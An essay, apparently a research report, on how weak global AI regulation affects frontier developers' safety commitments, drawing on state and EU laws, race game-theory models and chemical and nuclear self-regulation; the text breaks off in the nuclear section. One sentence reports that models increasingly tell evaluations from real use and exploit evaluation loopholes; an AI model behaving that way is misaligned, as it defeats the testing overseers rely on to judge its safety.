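# How the lack of strict worldwide AI regulation affects the safety commitments companies make and keep

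## The claim, and the rules that bind AI companies today

The companies that build the most capable AI systems publish policies on how they intend to keep those systems safe, and for the most part no law required them to. In September 2023, for example, the American company Anthropic promised in such a policy to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind what the models could do. This section covers who, if anyone, could make a company stop training if it broke such a promise.

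In 2023, no authority had the job of comparing an AI company's safety policy with what the company was doing and ordering it to stop training if it broke the policy. Employees could have resigned, journalists could have written about it, and a court might have found grounds to act under the general law against misleading the public. People who work on AI policy often blame this gap on the lack of a binding worldwide rule for AI companies. They argue that without one, companies make weak promises, soften them when they become inconvenient, and answer to nobody when they break them. This causal claim is harder to establish than it sounds.

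### The terms

*Frontier AI* means "the most advanced and capable AI models at a given time" (Sexton, 2026, *What Are Frontier AI Models?*), together with the systems built on them. Which models qualify changes over time, which makes the term hard to define in law, and lawmakers have mostly settled on the amount of computation used in training as the measure. Sexton thinks this is a workable proxy but wants definitions based on what models can do. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model as one whose training, including any later fine-tuning, used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A company that trains such models is a *developer*.

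A *voluntary commitment* is a public promise about safety that no law required the company to make. The most detailed are in *safety frameworks*, companies' published policies on how they test for severe risks and what they will do when they find them. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025.

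Most frameworks are built around *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. For example, a company might promise that once a model can give a novice real help in making a biological weapon, it will not release the model without filters and security of a certain strength. The promise to pause training applies when a model is about to reach a threshold and the safeguards do not exist yet.

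Companies practise *self-regulation* when they set, check and enforce rules of this kind themselves, alone or as an industry. AI governance currently relies heavily on it. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compares six ways of governing AI, from sentencing software in American courts to the promises of the leading developers, and calls those promises "the actually operative governance mechanism for the most capable AI systems".

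### Four steps, and three other explanations

The claim about the missing law is really a chain of four claims:

1. Without strict global regulation, companies write their own safety rules.
2. The rules they write are weaker than the risk calls for.
3. Competition pushes them to relax those rules.
4. Nobody outside the company can make it comply.

Any of these could be true while the others are false, so each needs its own evidence.

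It is fairly clear that AI companies write their own rules, but doubtful that the lack of strict regulation is the reason. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier AI that require large developers to publish a safety framework but let them choose the thresholds. Companies therefore still write their own rules, at least under the kind of law that American states have managed to pass.

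Showing that the rules are too weak requires a measure of risk that does not come from the companies. The Illinois act supplies part of one by defining a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. This definition sets the size of the harm but not how likely it may be before a company has to hold back. Without that threshold, two sensible people can read the same framework and disagree about whether it is strict enough.

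The worry about competition is common among governments. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the European Union's representative warned against a race to the bottom at a United Nations meeting in Geneva in July 2026. But a relaxed rule alone is not evidence of a race, because companies also drop rules that turned out to be badly designed, and the announcements can read much the same. Showing a race would require some sign that the company would have kept the rule if its rivals had kept theirs.

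On compliance, Rost borrows a test of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens. Others must be able to observe the company's conduct, and the company must have to justify itself to a competent body that can impose consequences. A published framework gives outsiders something to observe, though the company decides how much. It does not create a body that can demand justification or impose consequences.

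There is also no control group. The claim is that companies would make stronger promises and keep them better under strict global regulation, but no AI developer has ever worked under such regulation. The evidence has to be indirect, drawn from other industries, theory, places where some law applies, and the record of particular promises. In all of it, at least three explanations other than the lack of regulation could also account for how companies behave.

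One problem is that the science of measuring these risks is immature. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the evaluations. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister who wrote one of the forewords to their report, describes the world's risk management frameworks as "still immature, with limited quantitative benchmarks". Rost argues that even full access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its training logs does not solve the problem. If that is right, even a regulator with unlimited powers would have trouble determining whether a model had crossed a threshold, and a new law would be as vague as the current frameworks.

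The kinds of promises companies break can help show whether immature science or the lack of law better explains their behavior. Anyone can check some promises, such as publishing a report before a release or disclosing an accident within a set number of days, so immature science doesn't excuse breaking them. If companies keep these promises and fudge only the ones about dangerous abilities, the science probably explains more than the lack of law does. If they break both kinds, the science doesn't explain much.

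Commercial pressure may also weaken safety commitments. Safety work costs money, and delaying a release costs more, even when a company has no rivals. A law that bound all developers equally would remove the competitive disadvantage of being careful but not the expense, and firms in heavily regulated industries cut corners too. Customers can also pressure a company to relax its own rules. According to Tanner and colleagues, a US presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 on the use of AI in national security orders the government to end its contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how it uses their products. A developer whose policy includes such limits could lose that business even if its competitors did nothing.

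Companies' influence over the law is the explanation that most weakens the simple version of the claim. If developers help to prevent strict rules, the lack of those rules is partly a result of what developers want, and it makes less sense to treat it as the cause of how they behave. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and pledges by the Washington think tank CSIS, provides considerable evidence of this influence. A 2024 California bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Industry opposed it strongly, the governor vetoed it, and none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains that requirement. New York's bill originally required developers to bring in outside evaluators, but legislators removed the requirement after what CSIS calls fierce opposition. California legislators added a similar requirement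 to their second bill in July 2025 and removed it before the final text. The bills that became law were modest and stayed close to what companies already did.

Still, AI companies influence these laws but do not control them. In July 2026, Illinois made yearly outside audits compulsory, a requirement that had been dropped from the other two laws. Developers have not always argued for less regulation, either. CSIS notes that in 2023 OpenAI publicly called for governments to license powerful models. CSIS also cautions that a company that prefers light rules may want flexibility more than it wants to do less about safety. That is possible, though the two motives are hard to tell apart from outside.

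All of these explanations are probably true to some extent, which makes them hard to separate. Rost has the same difficulty in his comparison of six designs. He rates voluntary promises the weakest, but concedes that he cannot say whether that is because the most capable models are the hardest to oversee or because the companies designed the promises that way. The comparison can't settle the question, because it covers only six cases and a single analyst rated them.

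### The law in December 2026

As used in this claim, *strict global regulation* has four parts. Its rules are binding, so a public authority or a court can enforce them with a penalty or an order. They cover every developer, wherever it has its headquarters. Someone outside the company checks whether it complies. A company that does not comply faces consequences. Many existing instruments have one or two of these parts.

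| Instrument | Binding? | Whom it covers | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (rules for general-purpose models) | Yes | Developers that offer such models in the EU, wherever they are based; extra duties for the riskiest models | The European Commission's AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction or recall of a model |
| California | Yes | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | State attorney general; state emergency office receives incident reports | Up to $1 million per violation |
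| New York | Yes, from 1 January 2027 | Same thresholds as California | State attorney general; an office in the financial regulator | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois | Yes, from 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Same thresholds as California | State attorney general; state emergency agency; yearly outside auditor from 2028 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
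| US federal policy (Executive Order 14409) | No | Developers that choose to take part | Federal agencies, with up to 30 days' access before release | None |
| China (rules on generative AI services) | Yes | Services offered to the public in mainland China | Cyberspace Administration of China | Warnings, suspension of the service, fines under other laws |
| South Korea (AI Basic Act) | Yes | AI businesses that serve the Korean market; extra safety duties for the largest models | Ministry of Science and ICT | Up to 30 million won (about $20,000), after a grace period of at least a year |
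| United Kingdom | No law specific to frontier AI | Developers that agree to testing | AI Security Institute | None |
| Council of Europe convention | Not yet in force | States that ratify it; companies only through national law | A conference of the member states | None for companies |

No row has all four parts. The EU AI Act comes nearest, because the European Commission can enforce it and it applies to any developer that wants European customers. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, lists the Commission's powers, which include requesting documents and obtaining access to a model to evaluate it. In September 2026, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

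The American state laws are much lighter. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says California chose to rely on disclosure rather than direct limits on what models may do. The fines are also small. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) shows that all three state laws count a developer as large once its yearly revenue passes $500 million. The maximum fine for a first violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for even the smallest company in that class. It is negligible for the biggest developers, although a finding by an attorney general may hurt a company's reputation more than the fine hurts its finances.

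On paper, the Council of Europe's AI convention looks the most like a global rule. The Council, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, calls it the first legally binding international treaty meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2026). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but not China or South Korea. Only the EU had ratified it.

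The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and enters into force on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed. If the four missing ratifications all arrived in December 2026, it would enter into force on 1 April 2027. Even then, it would bind states, and each would decide how to deal with private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's principles to companies, while Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures". The EU has declared that it will meet the obligation mainly through the AI Act, so the treaty would add little to the law that already applies to developers selling in Europe.

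No instrument in the table requires a developer to stop training when a model reaches a level of danger set by a government. China's rules do not cover a model that a company trains but never offers to the public. The European powers to restrict or recall a model matter commercially, but they apply to its place on the European market, not to a training run in another country. The state laws come closer in one respect, because they require a large developer to follow the framework it has published. If that framework includes a promise to pause, California's attorney general can already act on it. But the developer may also remove the promise. The Illinois text, which is largely the same as California's, requires the developer to publish the changed framework and a justification within 30 days, but not to get anyone's permission.

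### No rules, fragmented rules, unenforced rules

Complaints about "the lack of regulation" tend to run together three situations that call for different remedies.

The US has almost no binding federal rules on frontier AI safety. Tanner and colleagues note that the executive order of June 2026 expressly disclaims any system of licences or permits, and a developer that declines to show the government its model before release breaks no law. The government still has power over developers, however. In the same month, CSIS reports, it used an export control directive to block people who are not US citizens from accessing two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. A government that can do that overnight could also bind developers in other ways, but so far it has chosen voluntary testing agreements with five of them.

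Elsewhere, rules exist, but they come from different authorities and use different definitions. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours under the New York and Illinois laws. The European rules cover more models than any of the state laws, and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation. Lawyers disagree about how much these differences matter. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an emerging patchwork. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a note on the same act from another firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, says the three states have "effectively established a de facto national compliance standard", because their laws are so alike and no developer of any size will stay out of all three markets.

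The second reading seems closer to the truth for the American developers. Overlapping laws are a nuisance to comply with, but a company that has to satisfy three of them is still regulated. Fragmentation weakens a company's promises when the company can avoid all the laws at once, or when one authority overturns another's rules. The latter is a current risk in the United States, where an executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

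Sometimes a rule is in force but nobody enforces it. The EU's duties for general-purpose models applied in full between August 2025 and August 2026, but during that year the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or fine anyone (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). A developer that ignored its duties was breaking the law but faced no immediate penalty. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The enforcement team, which is responsible for monitoring AI companies worldwide, had 38 people when the Commission presented it (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*).

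Delayed start dates have the same effect, less visibly. South Korea's act has been in force since January 2026, but its fines are on hold. The governor of Illinois has signed the strictest audit requirement in the United States, but the act's duty to have a safety framework doesn't begin until 2028, so a large developer that abandoned its own framework in December 2026 would not be breaking the act.

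## Models of competition between developers

The third step in the argument about missing regulation is that competition pushes companies to relax their own safety rules. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when competition would have this effect and what would prevent it, but not whether competition weakened any particular promise.

### Two developers and one safeguard

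Suppose two developers, A and B, have each promised to keep a burdensome safeguard, such as a month of outside testing before every release. Each decides privately whether to keep or drop it. The table gives the payoffs, A's first, in a unit that covers everything a developer cares about.

| | B keeps | B drops |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 10, 10 | 4, 12 |
| **A drops** | 12, 4 | 6, 6 |

Suppose two developers, A and B, have each promised to keep a safeguard. If B keeps its safeguard, A gets a payoff of 10 by keeping its own and 12 by dropping it. If B drops its safeguard, A gets 4 by keeping its own and 6 by dropping it. A gains 2 by dropping its safeguard whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore drop their safeguards and get 6 each, although each would have got 10 if both had kept their promises. This situation, known as the prisoner's dilemma, can arise even when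 both developers are careful and sincere. Proof that B was keeping its promise would not help, because A would still gain 2 by dropping its safeguard.

Suppose a law fines a developer an amount F for dropping the safeguard, and a regulator catches violations with probability p. The expected fine is pF, so a developer that drops the safeguard gets 12 − pF if its rival keeps it and 6 − pF if its rival drops it. Keeping the safeguard is better in the first case when 10 > 12 − pF and in the second when 4 > 6 − pF, and both conditions reduce to pF > 2. If the regulator catches every violation, the fine has to exceed 2, which is what a developer gains by dropping the safeguard. If it catches one in four, the fine has to exceed 8. With a large enough fine, both developers keep the safeguard and get 10 instead of 6, so both have reason to want the law. The maximum fines in the American state laws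 are small, so they would deter a developer from breaking a promise only when it has little to gain.

In this game, a fine that is too small has no effect. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents a model in which a weak minimum safety standard can make the result less safe than no rule at all. Two companies at different points in one chain of development choose how much to invest in safety and in performance, and a regulator can set the minimum standard. Some standards leave both companies better off than no rule, because each can rely on the other to do what it said it would.

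### When trust can replace a penalty

If the table's payoff for dropping alone is 9 instead of 12, A's best choice depends on what it expects B to do. If A thinks B will keep with probability q, keeping is worth 10q + 4(1 − q), or 4 + 6q, and dropping is worth 9q + 6(1 − q), or 6 + 3q. Keeping is better when q is above 2/3. At q = 0.5, A expects 7 from keeping and 7.5 from dropping, so it drops. At q = 0.8, it expects 8.8 from keeping and 8.4 from dropping, so it keeps.

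If an inspector raised each developer's confidence that the other would keep the safeguard from 0.5 to 0.8, both would keep it, even if the inspector had no power to punish. The inspector could be fallible, as long as it was credible enough to raise both developers' confidence above 2/3. Verification, meaning a check by someone outside the company that it did what it said, can therefore replace a penalty in this game, often called a stag hunt or trust dilemma. It can't in the prisoner's dilemma, at least when the developers choose only once.

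Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then working at OpenAI, give the general inequality behind this calculation in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They argue that companies that want to develop AI responsibly may still underinvest in safety because they are racing each other. They list five things that make cooperation more likely: more trust, a higher payoff when both cooperate, a smaller loss for a developer that cooperates alone, a smaller gain for one that defects alone, and a worse outcome when both defect. More trust helps a developer reach the threshold for cooperating, and the other four lower it. For example, if a developer that kept its safeguard alone got 5 instead of 4, A would only need q to be above 1/2.

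Real developers release model after model, which also changes the first game, where being the only one to drop a safeguard pays 12. Suppose each developer responds to a rival's dropped safeguard by permanently dropping its own, and values each round at 80% of the one before. Keeping the safeguard forever is then worth 50 to A. Dropping it is worth only 36 if B notices after one round, but slightly more than 50 if B takes five rounds, so A then gains by breaking its promise. Developers can therefore have reason to keep a promise without any law, even in a prisoner's dilemma, if rivals find out quickly when someone breaks it.

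Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study this possibility with more realistic timing. Two profit-seeking firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, while safety advances at a fixed speed that neither controls. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, the firms race, and joint restraint can't last. If it is high enough, the firms can't both keep racing, because the leader gains by slowing briefly even if its rival never does. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or restraint can persist, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. In one such case, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.340 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.345 if it races from the start. That small difference is enough to stop either firm from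 slowing first, even though each would do better if both held back.

Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. Developers use models internally before releasing them, so a firm whose rival sees only released models can race unnoticed and keep the lead it builds. Fudenberg and Koh find that when risk is intermediate, firms sustain joint restraint only if the delay between building a model and deploying it is short enough. They suggest that an evaluator working inside the company could shorten this delay in practice.

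Better monitoring does not always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents an earlier model in which each firm can stop developing for good, but its rival learns of the stop only after a lag. When the risk is high relative to the profit from continuing, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. If news travels too slowly, both may race forever, which in the model always ends in disaster. Faster news usually makes stopping safer. But if a firm suspects that its rival will never stop, faster news also gives it more reason to keep going until it has proof that the rival has stopped. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can therefore cause an agreement to stop together to fail, and stopping becomes possible again only once detection is much faster still.

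Some evidence suggests that people behave conditionally in such games. In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which reuses the game, describes its rules. A safe choice moved a player forward by 1 and an unsafe one by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each. Unsafe choices raised a player's risk of losing everything, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Early momentum, the opponent's behavior and fear of falling behind led participants to choose unsafe development, which attitudes to risk alone did not explain. The participants were individuals, not companies with boards and investors, so the results support an assumption of the models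 more than any forecast about developers.

### What rivals know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race and appears to reach the opposite conclusion about transparency. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner then causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus its safety level. Teams also have a level of enmity, e, which ranges from 0, where they don't mind who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

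The probabilities of disaster below follow from the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive.

| What each team knows | Two teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | Five teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | Two teams, μ = 0.5, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 78% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 67% |

In every column, risk is lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning unless it cuts safety, and a leader that can see a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front. Whether risk is higher when teams know everyone's capability or only their own depends on the enmity between them and on how much capability matters to winning.

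This result does not conflict with the argument for verification, because the teams in the model learn only how capable their rivals are. They also choose their safety level once and cannot respond if a rival cheats. An inspector who confirmed that a developer had done its testing, without revealing the results, would increase trust without showing who was ahead. In practice, it may be hard to release one kind of information without the other. For example, a developer that announces that a model has reached a capability threshold also tells its rivals how good the model is.

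The first two columns of the table also show the effect of adding competitors, and newer work mostly supports the conclusion that it reduces safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same resources among more firms moves spending toward speed. Past a critical market size, firms race toward artificial general intelligence even though reaching it has a negative expected payoff for them. Armstrong and colleagues found one exception, which occurs when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. Extra teams then lower the risk because a weak team is less likely to win.

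### Pledges that carry a penalty

A law that punishes all risky development may also punish risks worth taking. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes punishing only developers that pledged to be safe and then broke the pledge. In its model, safe development is slower and costs more, while unsafe development can lead to a setback that wipes out the developer's gains. If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development, the model's formulas imply that it is best for developers as a group when the risk of a setback is below 33%. When the risk is above 78%, safe development is best even for a developer that considers only its own interests. Between those levels, the group would do better if everyone were safe, but individual developers have an incentive to be unsafe.

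In a model by Han and colleagues, two developers can agree before each race to develop safely, and the agreement holds only if both sign. A developer that refuses to sign may take risks without sanction. If a developer signs and then cheats, its partner or an outside institution (the paper suggests the European Union or the United Nations) slows it down. The researchers simulated a population of developers that tend to copy whichever strategy earns the most. Punishing every unsafe developer suppressed useful risk-taking in the lowest range of risk. Optional agreements avoided this, and in the middle range they also reduced unsafe development where punishment was not very efficient. But when punishing a cheater slowed the punisher as much as the cheater, some cheaters survived.

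This supports voluntary commitments only if somebody enforces them. It also makes competitor clauses, which make a safeguard depend on what rivals do, look better than they usually do. In the lower part of the middle range, the most successful developers sign the agreement, keep the safeguard if the other side signs too, drop it otherwise, and punish anyone who cheats. A developer that kept the safeguard whatever its rivals did would be easier to exploit. The clause helps in this model because developers that break the agreement are punished. Without that punishment, each developer can sign and then cheat, as in the first game.

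The warning about over-regulation is harder to apply to frontier AI because in the baseline model, set out in *To regulate or not* (2019), the risk falls only on developers that skip precautions. If an accident also harmed the public, there would be fewer cases in which racing ahead is best for everyone, and less reason to exempt a developer that refused to pledge.

### One developer outside the law

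In the first table, a company that drops its promise alone gets 12. If the law applies only to A and the expected fine is 3, A gets 10 by keeping its promise and 9 by dropping it when B keeps, and 4 by keeping and 3 by dropping when B drops. A therefore keeps its promise, while B faces no fine and drops. A ends up with 4 and B with 12, whereas each would get 6 with no law.

The law has made A adopt the safeguard, but it doesn't cover B, whose models still lack the safeguard. A is 2 worse off than it would be without any law, while B is 6 better off. A therefore has a reason to oppose the law or move, even if it would welcome the same law applied to both companies. Askell and colleagues warn that AI companies can relocate fairly easily, so national rules might lead countries to compete for them.

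If a developer gets only 9 by dropping its promise while the other keeps its own, the same partial law works much better. B knows that the law holds A to its promise, so B gets 10 by keeping its own promise and 9 by dropping it. Both keep their promises, although the law binds only A. Whether a rule has to be worldwide therefore depends partly on which table better describes real competition, and also on whether capable developers exist outside the law's reach.

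In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models how quickly three developers move from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field. In the model, they take 18 months when they race and 69 months when a common rule limits how much computing power each may use to make models more capable. The rule lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 4%. If only one developer adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly, and much of the benefit is lost. Requiring every developer to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, without limiting speed, lowers the chance of catastrophe only to 54%.

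Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord has no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of development, so in the model the race continues at the same pace. On this view, a promise to pause matters more than a promise to do more safety work, but it is also harder for a company to keep alone.

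Gan acknowledges that these figures are illustrative. The 75% comes from another group's worked scenario. Gan also assumes that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, then sets the strength of the rivalry so that the model produces that share. The model can therefore show what follows from intense rivalry, but it is not evidence that rivalry is that intense.

### Customers, insurers and staff

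One objection to this argument is that the market already rewards safety. Businesses want products that work, insurers charge more for risk, and skilled employees can leave a company they think is reckless. In the worked game, any of these pressures could replace the fine. If keeping the safeguard earned a developer an extra 3 from its customers whatever its rival did, both developers would keep it.

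The effect of market pressure to keep a safeguard depends on whether that pressure requires a safer rival. Customers who object when a developer drops the safeguard can switch only while another developer still keeps it. Their switching lowers the payoff from dropping it alone, perhaps from 12 to 9, but leaves the payoff at 6 when both developers have dropped it. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into the trust game, where both developers may keep their promises or both may drop them. Employees who leave for a more careful competitor have the same effect. A higher insurance premium for any developer without the safeguard works more like a fine, and an increase of more than 2 would make keeping the safeguard the better choice whatever the rival does.

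Askell and colleagues accept that companies have incentives to make AI safe but doubt that these are strong enough. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is. Many of the people an accident would hurt are not customers, and the damage could exceed what a company or its insurer can pay. They think these pressures work better in older industries such as pharmaceuticals because regulation, liability and market forces together have made unsafe products costly to sell. Some customers, including the US government, also press companies to do less on safety.

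Other models suggest that customer pressure works best alongside enforcement. *Trust or Check?* (2026) models users who deal repeatedly with the same developer and decide how closely to monitor it. In this model, stronger punishment makes safe development more attractive in the long run, while weak enforcement lets unsafe strategies persist. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) cites an earlier finding by the same team that development was safe only when users based their trust in developers on how effective the regulators were. It then examines whether investigations of developers by journalists and other commentators could serve as a soft form of regulation.

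### Which game, and for what stakes

Some models produce a prisoner's dilemma almost by assumption. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a contest between two economies in which each one's payoff is its own capability minus a multiple of its opponent's. If safety work slows capability growth, each side loses ground by being careful alone, so both cut safety to the minimum. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues instead that a race between states to build superintelligence is a trust dilemma, because the race is so dangerous that each side would rather hold back if the other did. It concludes that an agreement could work even if verification were far from perfect. The second game gives a similar result. If the payoff when both drop their safeguards fell from 6 to 4.5, A would keep its safeguard whenever it thought the probability of B doing the same was above 1/3.

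*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also rejects the prisoner's dilemma, and cautions against reading much into the numbers in such tables beyond their order. The order determines which game the developers are playing, but how large a fine must be (above 2) and how reliable an inspector must be (above 2/3) depend on the sizes of the payoffs, which nobody has measured for real developers. Those sizes depend partly on how likely a disaster is. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, has sliders so that readers can enter their own estimate of that likelihood.

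How much safeguards slow developers is also disputed. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) challenges the belief that safety oversight slows developers so much that a country must give it up to stay competitive. If the paper is right, a developer may gain little from dropping a safeguard, or even lose by it. But the paper also reports that a mandatory security assessment delayed a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu by about six months, a long time in this industry.

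The models also allow only two outcomes for a promise, kept or broken. Askell and colleagues concede that real companies cooperate to varying degrees, may fall short without intending to, and may make agreements so unclear that nobody can tell whether they have broken them. A vague promise weakens every remedy in the worked game, because a regulator can't fine a company for violating a requirement the promise never specified, and an inspector can't confirm that the company met it.

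The two tables predict different behavior in one situation, when a developer is sure that its rival is keeping the safeguard. The developer drops the safeguard if the payoff for dropping it alone is 12, and keeps it if that payoff is 9. Executives who say they would slow down if everyone else did are in effect claiming that the second table describes their situation, but they give up nothing by saying so.

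## What self-regulation achieved in other industries

Some older industries have decades of records of what companies did after they promised to police themselves. In the United States, chemical makers relied mostly on peer pressure, nuclear plants on inspections by an institute they had set up, and stockbrokers on a private body with legal power to expel firms.

### Chemicals

During the 1980s, the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, partly because an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In October 1989, the industry's main trade association responded with Responsible Care, a program that every member had to adopt. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices.

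The chemical industry's Responsible Care codes specified procedures for companies to adopt but not the results those procedures should achieve. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) notes that the pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Each company set its own targets, graded its own progress once a year and sent the result, signed by the chief executive, to the trade association. No outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members described its enforcement as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Its policy was to revoke the membership of persistent offenders, but it had never expelled a company for falling short.

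US factories have had to report their toxic emissions to the government since 1987, whether or not their owners belong to the association, so King and Lenox could compare members with non-members. They used data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then scored each factory by how far its emissions were above or below what they estimated a factory of its size and product type would normally emit that year.

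The firms that joined were dirtier than others in their sectors, and in the simpler models they then improved more slowly than non-members. Once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant. They are therefore cautious about saying the programme did harm, but more confident that it did not help. The models explain little of why some firms improved more than others, and members may have looked dirtier partly because they reported more carefully.

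Over the same ten years, the whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half. But members of Responsible Care improved no faster after 1990 than before, while firms outside the programme sped up, so the industry-wide fall alone is not evidence that the programme worked.

Companies choose whether to join such a programme, which can bias the comparison in either direction. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, also doubt some of the data King and Lenox used. For example, a plant whose output fell by 20% might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80. Their own method relies on firms joining with all their plants at once. If local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Dow may become more likely to join, but that pressure should not directly change what its plant in Louisiana emits. The final version of the study, *Does industry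 self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), found that members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to equivalent plants outside the programme. The earlier version, with fewer plants, found an increase only in some models, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Neither version found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

The same two economists reach nearly the opposite conclusion about accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they estimate that Responsible Care prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a cut of 69.3%. Using a second method, they estimate only 0.66. One plausible reason for the difference from pollution is that an explosion damages the company's own plant, while most of the harm from emissions falls on other people. If AI is similar, developers might be better at keeping promises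 that protect themselves, such as securing a model against theft, than promises that mainly protect the public.

From 2005, the association required every member to be certified by an independent third party. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* found no statistically significant effect on accidents at 1,460 facilities. These results are evidence against the view that outside audits are enough. Perhaps this is because an auditor can only check whether a company meets the code's requirements, and a company can follow every procedure in a code without emitting less.

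Responsible Care still exists. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers 2026* reports that the most serious class of process safety events has fallen 24% since 2017. But the figures come from members and cover only members, so they can't show whether the programme caused the fall.

### Nuclear power

After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979, the companies that ran American reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). A panel appointed by President Carter had recommended it, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). INPO inspects plants with teams that include employees of other nuclear operators. In a presentation on why the system works, INPO's former head James Ellis lists numerical grades, follow-up, pressure from the rest of the industry, an effect on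 insurance rates, and confidentiality. Plants may speak more frankly to inspectors who keep the results private, but the public then can't check those results.

The operators had a strong financial reason to care about safety at each other's plants. Jack Devanney, a writer who harshly criticizes the government's nuclear inspectors, argues that the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on nuclear liability, in effect made the plants each other's insurers, so an accident at one could cost them all. He adds that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance, so membership is voluntary only in theory.

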